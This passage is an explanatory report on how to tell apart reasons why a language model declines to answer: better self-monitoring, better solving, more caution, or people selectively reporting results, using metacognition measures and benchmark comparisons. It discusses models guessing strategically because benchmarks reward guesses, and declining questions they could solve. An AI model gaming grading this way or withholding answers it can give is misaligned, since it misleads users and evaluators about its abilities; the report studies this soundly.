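# When an AI model declines to answer: telling self-knowledge, problem-solving ability and selective reporting apart

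## Why a model might decline to answer

An AI model abstains, or declines, when it gives no answer to a question or reports that it found none. This report covers large language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that learn from huge quantities of text and that people use to look up facts, write code and prove theorems. These models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Newer models more often reply "I don't know" or "no solution found" instead. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of abstention to work by Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should refuse to classify, depending on how bad an error would be compared with a refusal.

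Grading practices help to explain why models guess. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a guess therefore never scores lower than a blank. When a newer model stops guessing, one possible explanation is self-knowledge. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* tentatively gave that explanation when two of the company's reasoning models left more factual questions unattempted than their predecessors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better at knowing its own limits* gave it when an OpenAI model returned "no answer" to the hardest problem of the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. At least three other explanations fit the same kind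 of result.

### One table, four explanations

Suppose a company's old model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 45 right and 55 wrong. The company then publishes results for a new model: 45 right, 15 wrong and 40 declined. Coverage, the share of questions that the model answers, fell from 100% to 60%. Accuracy when answering, the share of its answers that are right, rose from 45% to 75%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a similar real case, in which a model that declined 52% of a set of factual questions and an older one that declined 1% got nearly the same share of all the questions right (22% and 24%).

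The most hopeful explanation is better monitoring. Monitoring is how well a model's confidence, or its choice to answer, separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose we retest the new model on the 40 questions it declined, using a forced-answer test, where it must answer every question, instead of a free-answer test, where it may decline. If it gets all 40 wrong, its total score is 45 out of 100, the same as the old model's. Suppose too that the old model was as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Then the new model solves no more questions than the old one, but it can identify 40 of its 55 failures in advance.

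If the model instead gets 30 of the 40 right on the forced test, its capability, meaning how many questions it gets right when it must answer every one, is 75, up from 45. It has become better at solving problems, but the published count of right answers shows none of that improvement. Declining was worthless, however, because the model gave up 30 right answers to avoid 10 wrong ones. It would have been right on 75% of the questions it declined, the same rate as on those it answered, which is what one would expect if it had picked the 40 at random.

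Models decline some questions that they can solve. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models true-or-false logic questions with "Unknown" as an extra option, then removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had chosen it. The models got about 66% right. Random guessing would get 50% right, so if the models guessed whenever they had no solution, they could solve about a third of the questions they had declined.

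The third explanation is that the model has only become more cautious. Caution is how confident a model must be before it answers, and it can change while monitoring stays the same. In this case, the forced test again yields no right answers on the 40 questions, but the old model already had low confidence on them and answered anyway. The new model has the same information but needs more confidence to answer. An instruction in the prompt might have been enough to cause this change. Kalai and colleagues propose instructions of this kind, which state the grading rule in the question. For example, if a blank earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, a model does best to answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

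Psychologists have long distinguished monitoring from caution in people. Signal detection theory, their standard account of decisions under uncertainty, gives an observer a sensitivity (here, monitoring) and a decision criterion (here, caution). *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) applies this theory to language models. In practice, monitoring and caution are easy to confuse. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests in which models choose to keep or withdraw their answers, includes a warning that this choice may measure response style as much as monitoring.

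The last possibility is selective reporting, in which the people publishing a result leave out runs, questions or model versions because of how they turned out. In this version, the new model answered all 100 questions and got 55 wrong, no better than the old one. After grading, someone struck out 40 of the wrong answers and recorded those questions as declined. If that person had deleted the questions instead, the score would still be 45 right out of 60, or 75%, but readers would see no declined column that might lead them to ask about the other 40.

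No score computed only from the counts of right, wrong and declined answers (45, 15 and 40 for the new model) can tell the explanations apart. For example, if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the old model gets −10 and the new one 30, whichever explanation is true. By itself, the fall in wrong answers from 55 to 15 is not good evidence of better decisions about when to answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that withholding answers at random also lowers the number of errors. If 40 of the old model's answers were removed at random, about 27 right and 33 wrong answers would remain. That is 22 fewer errors, but accuracy when answering would still be 45%.

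### Telling the explanations apart

Three further pieces of information do the work that the table cannot.

| Explanation | Right answers among the 40, when forced | New model's capability | Old model's confidence on the 40 | Who withheld, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring | 0 | 45 | No lower than elsewhere | The model, before grading |
| Better solving | 30 | 75 | Does not matter | The model, before grading |
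| More caution only | 0 | 45 | Already low | The model, before grading |
| Selective reporting | 0 | 45 | Does not matter | A person, after grading |

Forced answers single out better solving, the only case in which the 40 questions yield right answers. (That holds for open questions. On true-or-false questions guessing alone would get about 20 of the 40 right, and the tester has to allow for it.)

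The old model's confidence can show whether the new model monitors itself better or is only more cautious. The test is to rank the old model's 100 answers by confidence and remove the 40 least confident. If only caution has changed, the remaining answers will match the new model's results exactly, with 45 right and 15 wrong. If the old model's confidence was uninformative, this is no better than removing 40 answers at random, which would leave about 27 right and 33 wrong. Zhang and colleagues use the same method, which they call matched coverage. They compare a model trained to decline with an ordinary model. A separate program withholds the ordinary model's least confident answers so that both models answer the same share of questions.

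Neither measurement exposes selective reporting. A forced test on the 40 questions produces 40 wrong answers, just as it would under better monitoring, and the old model's confidence was measured on a different model. Outsiders who can run the new model may notice that it answers everything, but the company may not have released it, or may have changed it since. Only a record of who withheld each answer, and when, can show whether the model declined or someone removed its answers. The time matters because a person who removes answers after grading can use the answer key to remove 40 wrong answers and no right ones without any skill, whereas a model has to decline without the key.

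Real changes will usually have a mixture of causes. If the model got 10 of the 40 declined questions right when forced to answer them, capability would have risen to 55. The declining would also have been informative, since the model would be right on 25% of the questions it declined and 75% of those it answered. Capability and monitoring can vary separately. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), models whose confidence was more informative gained more accuracy from declining half the questions, but their final accuracy depended on how well they solved the questions to begin with.

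### Who can withhold an answer

When a results table lists a question as "declined", either the model or the harness may have declined to answer it. A model can decline by writing "I don't know" instead of an answer, often because its developer trained it to. The harness is the software around a model that runs several attempts, checks them and decides what to submit. Kalai and colleagues built a very simple harness that asked a model the same question twice, had the model judge whether the two answers agreed, and submitted nothing if they did not. On 4,326 factual questions, this reduced the number of wrong answers for each of the four models they tried, but it also removed some right answers.

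A harness can also withhold an answer by accident. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes one pass of a proof-searching system in which three models reviewed each attempted proof. Two of them found the proof faulty. The third never delivered a review because its provider's server returned an error, which the software stored as a rejection identical to the other two.

The experimenter also decides which attempts and questions count. One common practice is best-of-n, producing n attempts and submitting or reporting only the best. Another is to drop a question. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) entered a system of the same name in a trial of ten research problems in mathematics. It submitted nothing on one problem because OpenAI's servers repeatedly timed out. They left that problem out of their detailed analysis as uninformative about the system, while *Continual Graph Memory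 and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) keeps it in the total. The system's score is therefore six out of nine or six out of ten, depending on the count. Schmitt and colleagues explain the exclusion and give the result out of ten in their abstract, but a table of scores alone would not show that the missing answer was due to timeouts rather than the model's judgement.

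Finally, the company that owns the model decides which results outsiders see, and when.

All four can affect a single result. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe running two versions of Aletheia, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, on an earlier set of ten research problems. They write that both versions returned nothing on four problems, either printing "No solution found" or running out of time. According to an appendix, however, one version had submitted a proof for one of the four, and a separate checking step marked it wrong and removed it. For each of the other six problems, the team used its own expertise to pick a preferred solution from the two versions. Internal permission rules then kept the team from publishing before the official solutions came out, so it e-mailed its solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the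 deadline.

InfoQ (2026) described the four blanks as Aletheia declining "rather than hallucinating a convincing but flawed answer". That gives the model too much credit for at least one run. If the checking step was right, the model did produce a flawed answer, and a filter caught it. Catching bad proofs is useful whichever part of the system does it, but this blank is evidence about the filter. Readers can tell this only because Feng and colleagues published the detail.

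### Trust, and the time of human checkers

A home user of the new model can expect the published 75% accuracy if it reflects better monitoring, better problem-solving or more caution. If it reflects selective reporting, the user gets 45%, because nobody is using an answer key to remove the mistakes. The best response to a refusal also depends on its cause. If the model declines because of monitoring or caution, the user should take the question elsewhere. If it declines at random and has a capability of 75, the user should insist on an answer, which will be right three times out of four.

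Which answers a model withholds matters more when no automatic check exists and a person has to read every answer. A checker must read 100 of the old model's answers to find 45 right ones, but only 60 of the new model's. Whether the reduced reading is worthwhile depends on what the other 40 answers contained. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that a filter for research results should reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid ones it rejects below a small fixed limit, because valid solutions to hard problems are rare and losing one may mean losing a discovery. By that standard, the new model does very well if the change came from better monitoring or more caution, because it withholds 40 of its 55 wrong answers and no right ones. If the change came from better solving, it withholds 40% of each kind,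 10 of 25 wrong answers and 30 of 75 right ones, which makes it a poor filter for a checker short of time.

Checkers already have more to read than they can manage. ACL, the main scholarly society for computational linguistics, found only in its final checks that more than 100 papers accepted to its 2026 conference cited literature that does not exist. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) attack OpenAI for releasing 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, with full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems, because human attention is finite. They hold that even a correct proof adds little until mathematicians have read and absorbed it. A model that was better at declining would not solve that problem, but it would spare readers the wrong proofs. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept a system that solves fewer problems if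 its answers were more often right. If the new model is only more cautious, the old model can already offer them that trade, because withholding the 40 answers in which it is least confident leaves the same 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones.

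## What the statistics can and cannot separate

The new model in the 100-question example left 40 questions blank, so the published counts are consistent with any capability from 45 to 85 out of 100. Its capability is 45 if it would have got all 40 wrong and 85 if it would have got all 40 right.

Analysts can narrow the range by assuming that the missing answers resemble the submitted ones. Since 75% of the submitted answers were right, this puts capability at 75. But that is the better-solving explanation, so making the assumption already means choosing that explanation over the others. Answers also do not always go missing at random. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a test of small models in which the software failed to parse 18.8% of responses on trials the models got right, but only 10.1% on trials they got wrong. Dropping the unparsed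 responses would have underestimated the models' accuracy.

### From forced answers to a monitoring score

A forced-answer test replaces the range with a number. It also shows how often the model chose to answer questions it can solve and how often it chose to answer questions it cannot. In the better-monitoring scenario, the new model answered all 45 questions it can solve, a rate of 1.00, and 15 of the 55 it cannot, a rate of 0.27. In the better-solving scenario, it answered 45 of the 75 questions it can solve and 15 of the 25 it cannot, a rate of 0.60 for both.

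The usual way to combine the two rates is the Type-2 AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. (Psychologists call a judgement about the world type 1 and a judgement about one's own answer type 2.) Here the only sign of confidence is whether the model answered. Under better monitoring, the model submitted every right answer and withheld 40 of its 55 wrong ones. A random pair of one right and one wrong answer is therefore ranked correctly in 40 cases out of 55 and tied in the other 15, where the model submitted both. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 40/55 plus half of 15/55, or 0.86. Under better solving it is 0.50, no better than chance. In general, if H is the rate of answering among right answers and F the rate among wrong ones, a simple choice to answer or decline gives an AUROC of (1 + H − F)/2.

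| Right answers among the 40, when forced | Capability | Rate of answering, right answers | Rate of answering, wrong answers | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (better monitoring) | 45 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 10 (a mixture) | 55 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| 30 (better solving) | 75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 85 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

In the last row, the model declined only questions it could solve, which is worse than declining at random. So without forced answers, the published counts are compatible with monitoring that is anywhere from worse than random to good.

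A new model that is only more cautious also scores an AUROC of 0.86, so that score is not evidence that monitoring has improved. The old model's score separates the two cases. The old model scores 0.50 if its confidence was uninformative, and 0.86 if it was already less confident on those 40 questions and equally confident on the rest. Selective reporting also produces 0.86 if a reader mistakes the blanks for the model's own choices.

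One hundred questions is close to the minimum for a score of this kind. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures of monitoring on data from people, calculating each score separately from odd and even trials. The two halves agreed well with samples of 100 trials (an average correlation of 0.86) and badly with samples of 50 (0.42). The number of errors matters too, so a model's monitoring becomes harder to measure on the same questions as the model improves. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a comparison of 33 models, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made only six errors on a test in which models could withdraw their answers, too few to show whether its withdrawals tracked its mistakes.

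### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory gives caution a number of its own. In its simplest form, every answer comes with a level of confidence. The levels for right answers form one bell curve and those for wrong answers form another, of equal width and usually centred lower. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The criterion, c, marks the level above which the model answers. Both follow from the two rates of answering:

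d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the mixture in the table, z(0.82) is 0.91 and z(0.33) is −0.43. That gives a d′ of 1.34 and a c of −0.24, which means a slight lean towards answering.

Suppose the developer makes this model more cautious and changes nothing else. If c rises to 0.45 while d′ stays at 1.34, the model submits about 32 of its 55 right answers and 6 of its 45 wrong ones. Accuracy when answering rises from 75% to about 84%, and coverage falls from 60% to 38%. The developer could truthfully report that wrong answers had dropped by more than half, although the model is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

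An instruction can shift the criterion of a real model. Richard and Philippe Servajean, in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5 and two other models tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing. In some runs, the prompt warned that one of the answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in all three tasks, and the other two models did so in most comparisons. This criterion governs the choice between two answers rather than the choice between answering and declining, but it is the same kind of quantity. However, the models' task sensitivity also differed appreciably in four of 27 comparisons between prompts, by as much as 41%. Experimenters therefore have to check whether a prompt meant to change only caution has changed capability as well.

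The Type-2 ROC curve plots H against F as the criterion moves from the strictest setting to the laxest, so it covers every possible level of caution. The AUROC is the area under this curve. A model that only answers or declines supplies a single point, and the formula (1 + H − F)/2 gives the area under straight lines joining that point to the corners of the graph. This usually underestimates the AUROC. For the mixture, the formula gives 0.74, whereas bell curves with a d′ of 1.34 imply 0.83. The shortfall also depends on caution. With c at 1.5, the same model would answer only 20% of the questions it can solve and 1.5% of those it cannot, and the formula would give 0.59. A very cautious model can therefore look like a poor monitor. Testers avoid the problem by collecting a graded confidence rating for every forced answer.

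Curves of error against coverage use the same ranking but are closer to what users care about. They plot the share of submitted answers that are wrong as the model withholds more of its least confident ones. In the example, the matched-coverage comparison checks one point on the old model's curve, at 60% coverage. If a new model's result lies on that curve, only the share of questions it answers has changed. A result below the curve means that monitoring or capability has improved, but it is unclear which.

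*Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, by Jon-Paul Cacioli, gives real examples of how the two combine. When Llama-3-8B-Base, a small model from Meta, withheld the less confident half of its answers to trivia questions, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct rose from 62.7% to 80.1%. Gemma's final accuracy was higher, but Llama gained more from declining, 26 percentage points compared with 17.

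### Calibration is a different property

Many papers report calibration instead. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

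Cacioli uses two imaginary models to show why this can mislead. Model A reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. Model B is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its confidence is 5 points too low on four-fifths of its answers and 60 points too high on the rest, for a calibration error of 16 points. But a user can remove all of Model B's mistakes by ignoring answers below 90% confidence, while Model A's confidence doesn't help find its mistakes. Model B's Type-2 AUROC is therefore 1.00, and Model A's is 0.50. Similarly, the old model in the 100-question example could achieve perfect calibration by reporting 45% confidence on every question, but that wouldn't help anyone choose which 40 answers to withhold.

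Calibration matters when deciding how cautious a model should be. An instruction to answer only when more than 75% sure works as intended only if the model is right about 75% of the time when it is 75% sure.

The way a tester obtains a model's confidence also affects the result. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100, and each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, the ranking of 20 models by their stated confidence had no correlation with their ranking on a set of tests in which models kept, withdrew or bet on their answers. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, but its stated confidence gave a respectable AUROC of 0.77. The two methods used different questions, which may account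 for part of the disagreement. A comparison between an old model and a new one is safe only if both express their confidence in the same way on the same questions. If the claim is about declining, the tester has to measure declining too, because a model may state its confidence sensibly and still decline the wrong questions.

### Correcting for capability

Monitoring scores tend to rise when the task gets easier, because clearer evidence makes an answer more likely to be right and also gives the model a better basis for its confidence. Rahnev found that the AUROC rose by more than two standard deviations, on average, between the hardest and easiest versions of three tasks. In Servajean and Servajean's tests of language models, AUROC and task sensitivity had a rank correlation of 0.9. A new model that solves more problems may therefore get a higher AUROC without being any better at using the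 information it has.

Psychologists' standard correction is meta-d′, which applies to tasks with two possible answers. In these tasks, d′ can measure how well an observer tells the two kinds of item apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would have needed to produce the real observer's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings used all the information behind the choice. A lower ratio means that some of that information was lost, and a higher ratio means that the observer learned something more after choosing.

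Servajean and Servajean found M-ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90 in their three models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUROC when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral-Medium-2508 had when distinguishing speech from writing, but Mistral had the higher M-ratio. DeepSeek's AUROC was higher because its task was easier for it. Rahnev found that the M-ratio also depends on difficulty, falling slightly as tasks become easier, but far less than AUROC does.

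Most questions that models decline to answer do not have two possible answers. Asking for the year of a treaty or a proof of a theorem calls for free text, so the model has no pair of stimuli to tell apart. Researchers sometimes work around this by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli. Cacioli, who used the M-ratio in an early version of the study, explains why this fails. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. Any departure from 1 reflects differences in the shapes of the two confidence curves, such as one being wider than the other.

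The objection applies to other researchers' published M-ratios. Dai and Wang report values between 0.62 and 0.92 for their six models on tests that include school arithmetic with free-form answers. They define both d′ and meta-d′ by comparing how often right and wrong answers exceed a confidence threshold, and only the threshold differs. If the bell curves had equal widths, d′ and meta-d′ would be equal at any threshold. Their finding that models give more useful ratings on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100 may well be right, but the M-ratio is weak evidence for it.

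### Metacognitive information

A measure from information theory avoids the need for two possible answers. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed asking how much a confidence rating reduces an onlooker's uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Dividing the reduction by the original uncertainty gives a fraction between 0 and 1:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the onlooker's uncertainty, in bits, about whether the answer is correct before seeing the confidence. H here means entropy, not the rate of answering used above. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a certain outcome has none. I(correct; confidence), the mutual information, is how many bits of that uncertainty the confidence removes.

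Under better monitoring, the new model gets 45 questions right and 55 wrong when forced to answer them all. The uncertainty about whether a given answer is right is therefore 0.99 bits, almost the same as for a coin toss. If the model chose to answer, the chance that it is right is 75%, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. If it declined, its forced answer is certain to be wrong, which leaves none. Since the model chose to answer 60% of the questions, the average uncertainty left is 0.49 bits. Knowing whether the model answered or declined thus removes about half of the original uncertainty, and the measure is 0.51. For the mixture, the measure is 0.18. Under better solving it is 0, because the chance of a right answer is 75% whether the model answered or declined.

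The measure cannot show whether high confidence goes with correct or incorrect answers because, as Dayan notes, swapping the labels "high confidence" and "low confidence" leaves the information unchanged. If the model could solve all 40 of the questions it declined, the result would be 0.20, slightly higher than for the mixture, even though the model declined only questions it should have answered. A tester also needs the AUROC to tell the two cases apart.

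Comparing models requires giving each the same number of confidence levels, because the measure increases with the number of levels that an observer can use well. Small samples also produce some information by chance, which has to be subtracted. Researchers estimate this amount by shuffling the confidence ratings among the answers.

Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, objects that Dayan designed the measure for two-choice tasks and that it does not readily apply to tasks with more alternatives. He proposes a more general version based on the stimulus, the response and the confidence together. But that version needs a fixed list of stimuli and responses, which free-text questions lack. Dayan's formula is more practical for a model that may decline, because it needs only a confidence rating and whether the answer was right.

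### Four small models and a faulty grader

Cacioli applied the measure to four open models with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli used the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the measure of confidence. It is higher when the model assigned those words a higher probability. The models could not decline to answer, so the study measures monitoring only through forced answers.

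At the standard temperature, metacognitive information on the larger set of questions ranged from 0.151 for Gemma-2 to 0.300 for Llama-3-8B-Base. All four models scored lower on a second set of questions, and their order changed, though Gemma-2 stayed below both Llama models. Across six categories of trivia, every model's confidence was least informative on science and technology. A model's score therefore depends on the questions used to measure it.

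The temperature results are the study's best evidence that capability and monitoring can change independently. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the accuracy of all four models. For three of them, metacognitive information stayed nearly constant, varying by no more than 0.027. The exception was Llama-3-8B-Base, whose confidence became clearly more informative as its accuracy fell. The questions and models were the same throughout, so differences in either can't explain the pattern.

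An earlier version of the study seemed to show a trade-off between solving problems and knowing when one has failed, largely because of errors by the automatic grader. The less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence appeared to be, without exception. But the grader marked a response right only if it matched or nearly matched an answer on an accepted list, so it often marked a right answer wrong when the model put it inside a longer sentence. Cacioli checked 1,200 responses against human judgements and found that the grader had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's.

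| Model | Accuracy, first grader | Accuracy, corrected | Information, first grader | Information, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

The corrected grader also accepts a right answer within a longer response. With this change, Mistral's accuracy rose 13 points, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four models to the third most. The rank correlation between accuracy and information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on the first set of questions and vanished on the second, and Cacioli withdrew the claim. With only four models, even −0.80 is weak evidence, because random orderings would produce a correlation at least that negative one time in six.

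A grader like this can distort measures of monitoring as well as accuracy. If a model is less confident in the wording of its longer answers, and the grader marks long answers wrong, then low confidence will predict the grader's mistakes and look like self-knowledge. About 18% of the responses that the corrected grader still rejects are right, and this rate differs between models by a factor of 2.4, so grading errors could easily produce small differences between models. The same risk arises whenever an old model and a new one write answers of different lengths.

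### What a wrong answer costs

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the price of an error. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, a blank earns nothing and a wrong answer costs λ points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect p − λ(1 − p) points from answering. This is more than the zero points for a blank when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If the penalty for an error is one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 75% for a three-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess with a chance of success is worth making.

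Most benchmarks use that last rule, so guessing can raise a model's score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions such a reply could still score below an answer containing errors. Developers who choose between versions of a model by these scores will tend to favour the version that guesses.

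This incentive makes the caution explanation more plausible. If old models guessed because guessing was rewarded, a developer could produce many more blanks by penalising errors, without improving monitoring.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question. The matching penalty for an error is t/(1 − t) points, which is the rule above solved for λ. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Testers could then vary t. As t rises, a model that monitors itself well and follows the instruction should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of those right. An ordinary benchmark run tests a model at only one threshold, set by the model or its developer and usually unknown to readers.

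If the tester has forced answers for comparison, they can also use penalties to calculate how many points declining gained or lost. With a penalty of one point, the new model's 45 right and 15 wrong answers earn 30 points. Under better monitoring, answering everything would have earned 45 − 55 = −10, so declining gained 40 points. Under better solving, answering everything would have earned 75 − 25 = 50, so declining lost 20 points. With a penalty of three points, declining makes no difference under better solving, because the model was right on 75% of the declined questions, which is exactly the threshold.

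### Easy questions mixed with impossible ones

A test that mixes very easy questions with impossible ones makes any model look better at monitoring. Rahnev and Fleming (2019) explain this in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* with an extreme case from vision research. Half of the images are blank, so people can only guess between two answers, and half are perfectly clear. People get 75% right overall, and they easily assign low confidence to the blank images and high confidence to the clear ones.

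The same arithmetic applies to a model given 50 trivial and 50 impossible true-or-false questions. It answers all the trivial ones correctly and guesses 25 of the impossible ones correctly. If it is confident only on the trivial questions, its AUROC is 0.83 and its metacognitive information is 0.38. Yet it cannot tell its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones, and it makes no errors to detect on the trivial questions. If the questions were open-ended and its guesses were never right, its AUROC would be 1.00.

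Milder mixtures have a measurable effect too. Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people compared patterns of varying contrast. They calculated five monitoring measures, first from the trials at each person's most frequent contrast and then from all the trials. Every measure was higher when the contrasts were mixed, although people did equally well on the task. The AUROC rose by 0.034 and the M-ratio by 0.178, so dividing by task sensitivity does not remove the problem. Dayan found that metacognitive information also rises when an observer's trials mix pure guesses and certainties.

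For language models, one remedy is to collect several answers to each question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) includes an example with two questions and ten answers to each. On the first question, the model gets nine answers right and gives all ten full confidence. On the second, it gets one right and gives all ten zero confidence. The AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 answers but 0.50 within each question. A user can use these confidence scores to decide which question to take elsewhere, but a harness cannot use them to choose the best of ten attempts at the same question.

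A model's confidence carries a good deal of information about how hard a problem is for other models. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) reworded competition mathematics problems in seven ways and measured how often a model's answers to the different versions disagreed. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the share of other models that failed on it. Even among problems the model got right, those with more disagreement tended to be harder for the other models, with average rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.55 on two sets of problems. What looks like a model's knowledge of its own failures may therefore partly be knowledge of which problems are hard for models in general.

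In the four models tested in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), stated confidence seems to reflect more than a general sense of which questions are hard. The paper compared right and wrong attempts only when the same fraction of three other models had solved the questions. Confidence still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.74, averaged over nine benchmarks and the four models. However, using three other models gives only four levels of difficulty, and questions within a level can still differ a great deal, so the AUROC for equally difficult questions could be lower.

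Mixed difficulty can distort a comparison if it affects the two sides differently. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, warns that it may, because different people can experience different mixtures of easy and hard trials. The same can happen with two models, even on identical questions. Suppose the old model was mediocre at both algebra and geometry, while the new one has mastered algebra but fails at geometry. For the new model, every question is either trivial or impossible, and its AUROC can rise just because it has learned to be confident about algebra.

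## Comparisons of models on published benchmarks

The easiest way to collect evidence is to give two finished models the same questions and count their right, wrong and declined answers. *Why language models hallucinate*, published by OpenAI in September 2025, includes such a comparison between o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini. Both are small OpenAI reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, which has a separate grade for questions a model does not attempt.

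### GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| o4-mini, with answers removed at random | 12% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The middle row is a calculation of how o4-mini would score if its answers were removed at random until it answered as few questions as GPT-5-thinking-mini. It would get 12 in every 100 questions right, compared with 22 for GPT-5-thinking-mini. A model with o4-mini's knowledge that declined at random could not have produced this result. Either GPT-5-thinking-mini is good at choosing which questions to decline, or it could have answered more questions correctly than it did.

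A forced-answer test would show which. Without one, the newer model's capability could be anywhere from 22%, if it would have got every declined question wrong, to 74%, if it would have got them all right. If its capability is 24%, the same as o4-mini's score, it would have got right only two of the 52 questions it declined in every 100, and its choices to answer or decline have a Type-2 AUROC of 0.79. If its capability is 46%, the AUROC falls to 0.50 and its choices are no better than random. But it would then be able to answer almost twice as many questions correctly as o4-mini, another small OpenAI model from the same year. A gap that large seems unlikely, so the model probably did decline mainly questions it would have got wrong.

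Even so, the newer model may not be better at monitoring what it knows. Perhaps o4-mini was just as unsure of the same questions and answered them anyway. To match the newer model by withholding its least confident answers, o4-mini would have to keep 22 of its 24 right answers while dropping 49 of its 75 wrong ones. Its confidence would need an AUROC of about 0.79 by the straight-line formula, or 0.90 if confidence follows bell curves. A score of 0.90 is possible but high, well above the 0.77 for DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence on other questions. OpenAI's post gives no confidence figures for either model, so we can't tell whether the newer model monitors itself better or is just more cautious.

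OpenAI's comments favour different explanations. The post attributes o4-mini's pattern to "strategically guessing when uncertain", which implies that o4-mini could already tell when it was unsure but had a lower threshold for answering. This is the caution explanation, whereas OpenAI tentatively favoured monitoring when it introduced SimpleQA. OpenAI also chose this pair of models to illustrate an argument about grading, so the pair is not a fair sample of how new models differ from old ones.

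### An index and a hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models from many developers, runs a benchmark whose main score includes a penalty for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions with short, exact answers on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models had no search tools and were told to say when they did not know an answer, because that was better than getting it wrong. Another model graded each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

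The benchmark has two measures that take declining into account:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially right + declined)

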